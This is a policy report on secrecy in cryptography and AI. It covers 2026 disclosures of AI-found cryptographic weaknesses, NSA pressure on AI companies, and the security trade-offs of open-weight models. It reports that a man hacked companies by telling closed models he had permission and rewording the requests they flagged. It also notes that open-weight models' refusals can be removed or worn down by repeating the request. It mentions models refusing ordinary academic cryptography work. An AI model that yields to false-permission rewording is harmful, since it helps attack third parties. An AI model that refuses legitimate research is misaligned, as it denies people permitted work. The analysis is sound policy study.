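In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, because programmers use it to communicate ideas.

An appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. It objected that officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason, take as long as they liked, and avoid prompt review by a court. The full court withdrew this opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. The case ended in 2003 without a binding decision from the appeals court. *Bernstein* is therefore a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests, although another appeals court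 also held in 2000 that source code is protected speech.

### What secrecy delayed and what openness gained

A government can keep its own research secret, but others may still make the same discovery. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the equivalent of RSA in 1973. The agency kept it secret, but the MIT group found it independently four years later. GCHQ did not acknowledge Cocks's work until 1997, when public-key cryptography was already protecting online shopping.

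Secrecy lasted longer for a powerful method of attack called differential cryptanalysis, which compares how small changes in a message alter its encrypted form. IBM researchers discovered it in 1974 while designing a cipher that became a US standard. They strengthened the cipher against the attack and, at the NSA's request, told nobody about it. Two Israeli researchers published the method in 1990. For about 16 years, secrecy kept the method from attackers who hadn't discovered it, but it also kept other designers from defending against it. In 1987, for example, the Japanese company NTT published a cipher, FEAL, that turned out to be very vulnerable to the attack.

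Openness let researchers test ciphers before the public relied on them. When NIST chose encryption methods to withstand future quantum computers, it invited researchers everywhere to attack the candidates. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke one candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST might have missed the flaw if it had tested SIKE only in secret, with fewer people looking.

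Official pressure in the 1970s and 1980s mostly delayed individual results by weeks or months. It probably also discouraged some people from entering the field, though nobody can count the papers they would have written.

### Anthropic's lattice results

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published work by unreleased Claude models on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice cryptography is secure because certain problems, such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, are extremely hard. Two of NIST's new quantum-resistant standards rely on such problems. Claude found a theoretical way to attack the mathematics behind them, as Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*.

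Anthropic first shared the results with the US government and a new panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The panel found that the method would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic said its results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in this type of lattice.

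This resembles the voluntary review of the 1980s, except that both the government and independent experts saw the work, so the experts could tell the public how serious it was on the day it was published.

### What officials and companies confirm

Two days later, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced in a joint statement on the NSA website that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not identify the companies or the algorithms. The NSA separately told owners of classified and military systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster move the same day, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

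On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said the findings did not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They were withholding their methods and making it harder for customers and staff to use their models to develop new attacks.

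The government's influence on a decision to withhold research is documented, but it is less certain whether the government also asked companies to stop doing the research.

### What rests on unnamed sources

Several news organisations reported such a request in early December. VandeHei (2026), in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

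A Reuters report the next day went further. It cited two unnamed people who said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google in November (Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026)). They also described rules that the NSA was considering:

- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
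- Companies would have to show the NSA any significant code-breaking results first.
- Ordinary customers would be less able to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption.

Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) reported that the NSA had "directed" the companies to limit their research, a stronger word than "asked", but that the agency's legal authority was unclear.

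On 8 December the NSA told Axios that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was working with the companies against foreign threats, as Lotz reported. The agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). It could have asked for one limited to cryptography and still believed that it was not slowing technology in general.

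OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming a request. He said on a podcast that the government "correctly has decided they get to make" the decision about who sees such work and when. His remark and the news reports make it very likely that there was some kind of request, even if the reports share sources. The request's wording, scope and legal basis are still unknown.

### A confusing warning

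Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, called the disclosure "messy and confusing" and wrote that the lack of details had led to increasingly dire speculation online. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, noted that people were mixing up the published lattice results with the secret findings. He thought NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, had not helped, because it named no algorithms and seemed to address only the lattice work. He understood that the experts who knew more had promised to keep quiet.

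Others guessed at the secret finding. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that it might be a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet's traffic, without a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier said that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was "broken". But as Matishak and Martin note, the NSA does not say in the guidance that the algorithms it tells operators to remove are weak, and those algorithms already lacked approval for national security systems.

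Even if Schneier's source was right, the attack may have been impractical, because cryptographers call a system "broken" when any attack beats its intended level of security. Defeating the elliptic curve P-256 should take about 2^128 steps. An attack that needed only 2^110 would be about 260,000 times faster, but would still take about 41 million years on a computer performing a billion billion steps per second. Without knowing how many steps the attack needed, the public could not tell whether it was an academic result or an emergency. The price of Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell sharply after the announcement.

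Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption but said businesses should still adopt the new algorithms quickly. The agencies had a reason to keep their warnings vague, because naming an algorithm tells attackers where to look. They could have helped the public more without naming one, for example by saying whether the attack was practical on any existing computer.

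Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. No public evidence shows that it did, but this suspicion is why many cryptographers are reluctant to let the agency decide what others may learn.

### Who holds the knowledge now

In 1977 the NSA knew far more than the academics it worried about, but in 2026 the companies made the discoveries and told the NSA, so the agency depends on their cooperation. It also has fewer parties to persuade than Inman, who needed a whole profession to cooperate, because a request to three companies covers most of the leading American models.

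Those companies also control a tool that other researchers rely on. MIT could stop mailing a paper without preventing mathematicians elsewhere from working on the same subject, but a model provider can refuse to help with a whole subject. Grubbs (2026) writes in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that colleagues were already finding that models refused ordinary academic work they would have helped with weeks earlier. He accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears that the restrictions could stifle independent research in cryptography. A professor with an NSF grant might lose access to the best models this way, although NSDD-189 says that the government may restrict unclassified work like hers only under a statute.

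One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own work if the government classified it. Before officials could classify a company's findings, they would need some control over them, perhaps through a contract. The proposed clearances might help establish that control.

### How long could the secret last?

Secrecy helps only until someone else makes the same discovery. Suppose each capable group has a 2% chance per month of finding a particular weakness. With *n* groups looking independently, the chance that the secret lasts *t* months is 0.98^(*n* × *t*). If one group is looking, the secret has an even chance of lasting about 34 months. With ten groups, that falls to about three and a half months.

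GCHQ's secret lasted four years in a small field. Today any developer with a strong enough model can search for weaknesses, and better models probably raise everyone's chance of finding one in any given month. Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If both figures are right, the pause had used up about two-thirds of the time in which American companies could study the problem alone.

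A short delay can still help if defenders use the time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new encryption by mid-2027. An executive order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish. Keeping research secret for a few months would therefore help the two companies much more than the agencies. It would not protect messages that a foreign state has already recorded and could decrypt later.

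Withholding a finished attack for that long is easier to justify than stopping researchers from looking for new ones. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) argues that limits on researchers would leave Americans more exposed, and *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports similar objections from industry and independent experts. If American companies stop looking for attacks, they will not know which of their systems a foreign laboratory could attack.

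The NSA's best reply is that stealing a company's unfinished work may be the easiest way for a foreign state to catch up. This is a serious worry, given how the leading developers rate against state hackers. It justifies keeping the research on isolated systems with fewer staff, which would address theft without ending the work. The *Financial Times* reported that the NSA had asked for something like this, according to Grubbs, with further work confined to small teams that cooperate with the agency.

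### Can anyone contest a request?

Davida could protest a written order, and Bernstein could challenge a licensing decision in court. An informal request gives a company much less to challenge. The company can refuse, but it may not feel free to if it needs government contracts and has seen officials switch off a competitor's model with a letter.

American law limits informal pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court stopped a Rhode Island commission from sending book distributors lists of "objectionable" books, although the commission claimed it was only giving advice. The Court confirmed in 2024 that officials may not coerce a private company into suppressing someone else's speech. Officials may still try to persuade the company, and coercion is hard to prove when the company says it agreed willingly, as Altman more or less has.

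Researchers who lose access to a model would have an even harder case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users who blamed the government for the removal of their posts lacked standing to sue, because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause them further harm. A cryptographer whose request was refused by a chatbot would face the same difficulty. The law also protects publishing more clearly than it protects experiments, so a request to stop research may be harder to challenge than a request to withhold the results.

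The government could make its requests easier to contest by putting them in writing, citing a legal basis and setting an end date. If the subject is too sensitive to reveal, a judge could review the request in a closed hearing, as judges already do with some surveillance orders.

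## When does openness help security, and when does it harm it?

Withholding research protects people only if publishing it would have helped attackers more than defenders. This balance depends on what a developer publishes. Defenders can often repair a software flaw within weeks of learning about it, but a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

### Short-run gains and long-run worries

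In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) separately considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expects more openness to be mostly good for society in the short run, since more people can use and improve existing work.

Bostrom's main long-run worry is that openness will lead developers to race. A developer can spend six months on safety tests and still finish first only if it is more than six months ahead. Sharing methods narrows such leads, and Bostrom fears that close competitors would accept greater risks to humanity's survival in order to move faster. How much this matters depends partly on how we weigh people alive today, who lose if progress comes too late for them, against future generations, who lose most from a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly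 good for both groups.

The narrow leads he worried about now exist, although distillation and job changes have contributed as well as openness.

### What attackers and defenders gain

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing AI research increases or reduces misuse. The table applies the factors they identify to a flaw in ordinary software and to an open-weight model with a harmful ability, such as planning cyberattacks.

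| Factor | Software flaw | Harmful ability in an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because finding a flaw is easier than making a scientific discovery | Only if they can train or steal a similar model |
| Can attackers use it? | Skilled ones can, and others can once somebody shares attack code | Yes, if they can rent the hardware, because the model supplies much of the skill |
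| Would defenders know anyway? | Often not, because software has many hidden flaws | They may foresee the danger but not its details |
| Can defenders use it? | Yes, the software's maker knows the code | Large companies can, but many small organisations lack the staff |
| How many more people will work on a solution? | The maker, and volunteers if the code is open | Potentially thousands of researchers |
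| Does an effective solution exist? | Usually, within weeks | Not in the model itself, since users can remove its safeguards |
| Can the solution reach everyone? | Mostly, through automatic updates | No, so potential victims have to protect themselves |

These factors usually favour publishing a software flaw once its maker has had time to prepare a fix. Other weaknesses are much harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Some AI misuse exploits human habits that a software update cannot change, such as trusting a familiar voice. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone.

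Publication most helps attackers who can use the published work but could not have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of capability the "Goldilocks zone". It is much larger for model weights than for a research paper, because weights help everyone who could run the model but could not afford to train it, while a paper helps fairly expert groups that lack the original idea.

Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers considering a risky publication to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the common defense that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. If researchers relied on that defense, ten groups could each publish because they expected the other nine to do so.

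Whether openness helps or harms security also depends on which harmful ability a model has. A model that is good at hacking can help defenders find and fix flaws in their own systems. Defenders gain less from one that helps someone make a biological virus, because a vaccine may take years to develop or prove impossible, and there is still none for HIV.

### When a fix reveals the flaw

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote before AI could do much hacking, and the case for publishing software fixes has since weakened. Open-source developers often add a fix to the public code before they send users an update. An attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, but this used to take time and skill.

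*Open-weight models*, a collection of studies from the AI research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test of this danger. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The program's developers could hold back the repair until the update is ready and publish both together. The code would then be closed only during the days when openness is most dangerous, but volunteers would have less chance to spot mistakes in the repair.

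### The added risk

A release is more dangerous if it gives attackers something they could not already get. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this difference the marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists their six steps for assessing it:

1. Specify the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
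2. Estimate the risk without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of how much the release would add to the risk.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose 10% of novices can complete a difficult step in a cyberattack with a search engine, and 12% can with a new open-weight model. The marginal risk at that step is 2 percentage points, even if the model's instructions look alarming. If existing defences stop the attack at a later step, the overall increase in risk will be smaller.

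Kapoor and colleagues found that research in 2024 was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several threats, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. Evaluations still rarely make the necessary comparison with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Without that baseline, a high score on a hacking test could mean that a model adds a serious danger or that it only matches what a free model could already do.

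Comparing each new model only with existing ones can also hide a gradual increase in danger. If ten successive models each add 2 percentage points to the novices' success rate, it rises from 10% to 30%, although each increase looks minor. A developer could avoid this by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do without AI. This would show how much danger had accumulated, while the comparison with existing models would show how much of it a single developer could still prevent.

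### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between closed and open-weight models sets a rough limit on how long a developer can keep a dangerous ability from becoming widely available. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of the leading open-weight models on 3 December and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached them. Epoch AI made similar comparisons for general ability and cybersecurity, and AISI made one for cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

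| Measurement | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| General ability, May 2026 (Epoch AI) | The best since January | 4 months on average |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

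AISI had measured a cybersecurity lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its figures suggest the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's later figure does not show that the gap has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests.

A model can be close to the frontier overall but much worse at hacking. AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, a simulated attack on a corporate network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

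These figures measure the time since a closed model went on sale. The developer had the model earlier and may have shared it with selected partners, so defenders can have more time than the lag suggests.

### What a few months can buy

Suppose that once a fix is available, half of the remaining vulnerable computers install it each month. If an open-weight model that can exploit the flaw appears after three months, 12.5% of the computers are still vulnerable. If it appears after six months, only 1.6% are.

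If the software's maker needs the first two months to find and repair the flaw, far more computers remain exposed. A three-month lag then leaves 50% of computers vulnerable, and a six-month lag leaves about 6%. A short head start therefore helps defenders much more if they can repair software quickly. In practice, updating slows toward the end, because some hospitals and factories run old machines that never get updates.

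The lag also limits what a thief gains from stealing a model already on sale. In general ability, the stolen copy would be about three months ahead of one the thief could download for free.

### American support for open weights

The 2025 AI Action Plan told federal agencies to create a supportive environment for open-weight models but left decisions about release to developers. It argued that open-weight models benefit start-ups and researchers, that businesses can use them without sending sensitive data to a provider, and that their widespread use abroad would give the United States influence. The government has since restricted closed American models, for example by making Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days, but it has not required licences for publishing weights.

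Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, almost a month after the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro became available. Withholding Ergo would probably have given defenders little extra time, at least against risks that depend on general ability. This argument would not apply to an American release that was clearly better than every other open-weight model.

### The costs of closing

Closed models are harder for outsiders to check because customers can only send them questions. Someone with the weights can also examine a model's internal workings, or retrain it to see whether its refusals survive. AISI says that some safety research, including work by its own Model Transparency team, requires access to the weights.

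Research on closed models can also be slow to build on, because other researchers can't repeat an experiment if the provider changes or retires the model halfway through. Published weights stay the same, and a university can keep using them for years. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model performed worse.

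Closing models also concentrates power, because a few companies then decide who may use the strongest tools, for what and at what price. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its terms.

Secrecy can slow security work, as it did for cipher designers who did not know about differential cryptanalysis. Developers could avoid this by publishing their defensive methods while keeping their model weights closed. This would follow Bostrom's distinction between openness about safety and openness about capabilities.

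### The costs of opening

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most ways of correcting a mistake, because it can no longer monitor users, ban a criminal or withdraw the model. Users can also train away the model's refusals.

Some open-weight models rarely refuse harmful requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused, but it answered after the request was repeated a few times. The low prices that help universities also let attackers afford many more attempts.

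Closed models' safeguards also fail, which reduces the marginal risk of releasing models openly. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a man in Addis Ababa who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to hack at least 14 companies. He was careless enough to edit his CV on a hacked computer that he used for attacks. He told the models that he had permission, and in more than 1,000 sessions they flagged only ten requests as violations. He got past these by rewording them.

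The case is a strong argument against relying on refusals alone. But a provider can learn from it, improve its safeguards and close similar accounts, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot do this for copies already downloaded.

### Releasing a model in stages

Developers have tried several arrangements between secrecy and full publication. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI then released progressively larger versions over nine months.

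Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing it. They wanted to show that partial publication was futile because a malicious group could do the same. They were right that the delay could not stop a competent team, but less capable attackers might not have been able to replicate the model. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full model in November. GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much damage, so the episode is weak evidence about the effect of delaying a dangerous model.

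Giving weights only to vetted researchers has a worse record. Meta did this with its first Llama model in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. Each recipient can copy the file, so a single leak makes the vetting pointless. If researchers instead use a model on the developer's computers, the developer can cut off anyone who breaks the rules. But researchers then cannot examine or alter the weights unless the developer provides tools for it.

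Z.ai found that GLM-5.3 was better at hacking than it had expected, so in August 2026 it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

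Two weeks is barely enough for one round of repairs. The delay may also have offered less protection than it seemed to. According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, all its improvements came from further training of the same base model as GLM-5.2. Since GLM-5.2's weights were already public, another well-equipped company could have attempted similar training without waiting.

Moonshot, which makes Kimi, instead deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This protects the public for longer than a two-week delay if the ability is hard to restore. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, so outside testers would need to measure how much computing power and expertise restoring the ability would take.

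### Mythos and the defenders' head start

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is the largest public test of giving defenders a strong model first. The company announced the release on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), saying the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

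Anthropic made the model available to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners used the model over the internet or through cloud services and did not receive its weights, so Anthropic could still withdraw access.

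Anthropic reported on 22 May that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Counts of discoveries can mislead, but outside firms checked most of a sample from Anthropic's separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. Of the 1,752 reported flaws in the sample that Mythos had rated serious, about 91% were real and 62% were serious.

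Repairs took much longer. Open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Based on the share confirmed in the sample, Anthropic estimated that its scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in all, so maintainers had fixed about 2% of the estimated total. Many reports were recent, and some repairs may have gone uncounted. Still, maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

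The head start therefore helped companies with their own engineers more than it helped volunteer projects. Governments could partly correct this imbalance by paying people to check and repair open-source software. Without more repairs, a longer head start would mainly leave more known flaws unfixed.

### Who chooses the recipients?

Anthropic chose the first recipients itself. Four of the launch partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested or agreed to invest in the company. This is an obvious conflict of interest, although any sensible list would include them because so many people depend on their software.

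In June, after Anthropic consulted the US government and others, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more recipients in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, and it required each partner to meet its security requirements. These are good criteria if access is scarce, because when the maker of a widely used program repairs a flaw, its users benefit without needing access to Mythos themselves. A small hospital with its own custom software benefits less.

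The US government soon helped decide who had access as well. After its June export letter shut down the successor, Mythos 5, the first organisations to regain access were American ones the government had approved, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A foreign water company could lose access even if it met Anthropic's requirements. The voluntary framework for "trusted partners" also lets officials help choose who gets early access to a model.

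Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. It could publish its criteria, hear appeals and reserve places for organisations with no commercial ties to the developer. It would also have to keep the group secure, because every additional recipient gives intruders another possible way in. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* links to a report that unauthorised users got into Mythos.

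### What happens when others catch up?

Anthropic's lead over other closed models was short. In April 2026, AISI observed exceptional jumps in hacking ability from both Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have similarly capable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards.

The weights of GLM-5.3 became public on 28 August, 143 days after the Mythos announcement. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, by Z.ai's figures, the model was slightly better at finding flaws than Fable 5, Anthropic's public model with safeguards, but worse at turning them into attacks. Open-weight models had therefore caught up at finding flaws in under five months.

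Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on improving cybersecurity. He is right that restrictions can't last, but they can give organisations time to make those improvements. For example, Mozilla's repairs are valuable even if every criminal later gets a model as good as Mythos.

Once an equally capable open-weight model exists, restricting the closed one mostly hinders defenders who obey the rules. Access to closed models should therefore widen as open-weight models catch up. Anthropic has begun to widen access. It now sells Fable, with safeguards, to the public and Mythos, the same underlying model, to vetted organisations. On 6 October it expanded its programme for security professionals to three levels of access. The price has also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview to $8 for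 Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic still vets the organisations that want fewer safeguards. Vetting is reasonable while open-weight models remain worse at carrying out attacks, but the company should have to justify it again whenever the gap narrows. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Vetting them all before the next open-weight model arrives would require a much faster process than the one that admitted about 200 organisations in two months.
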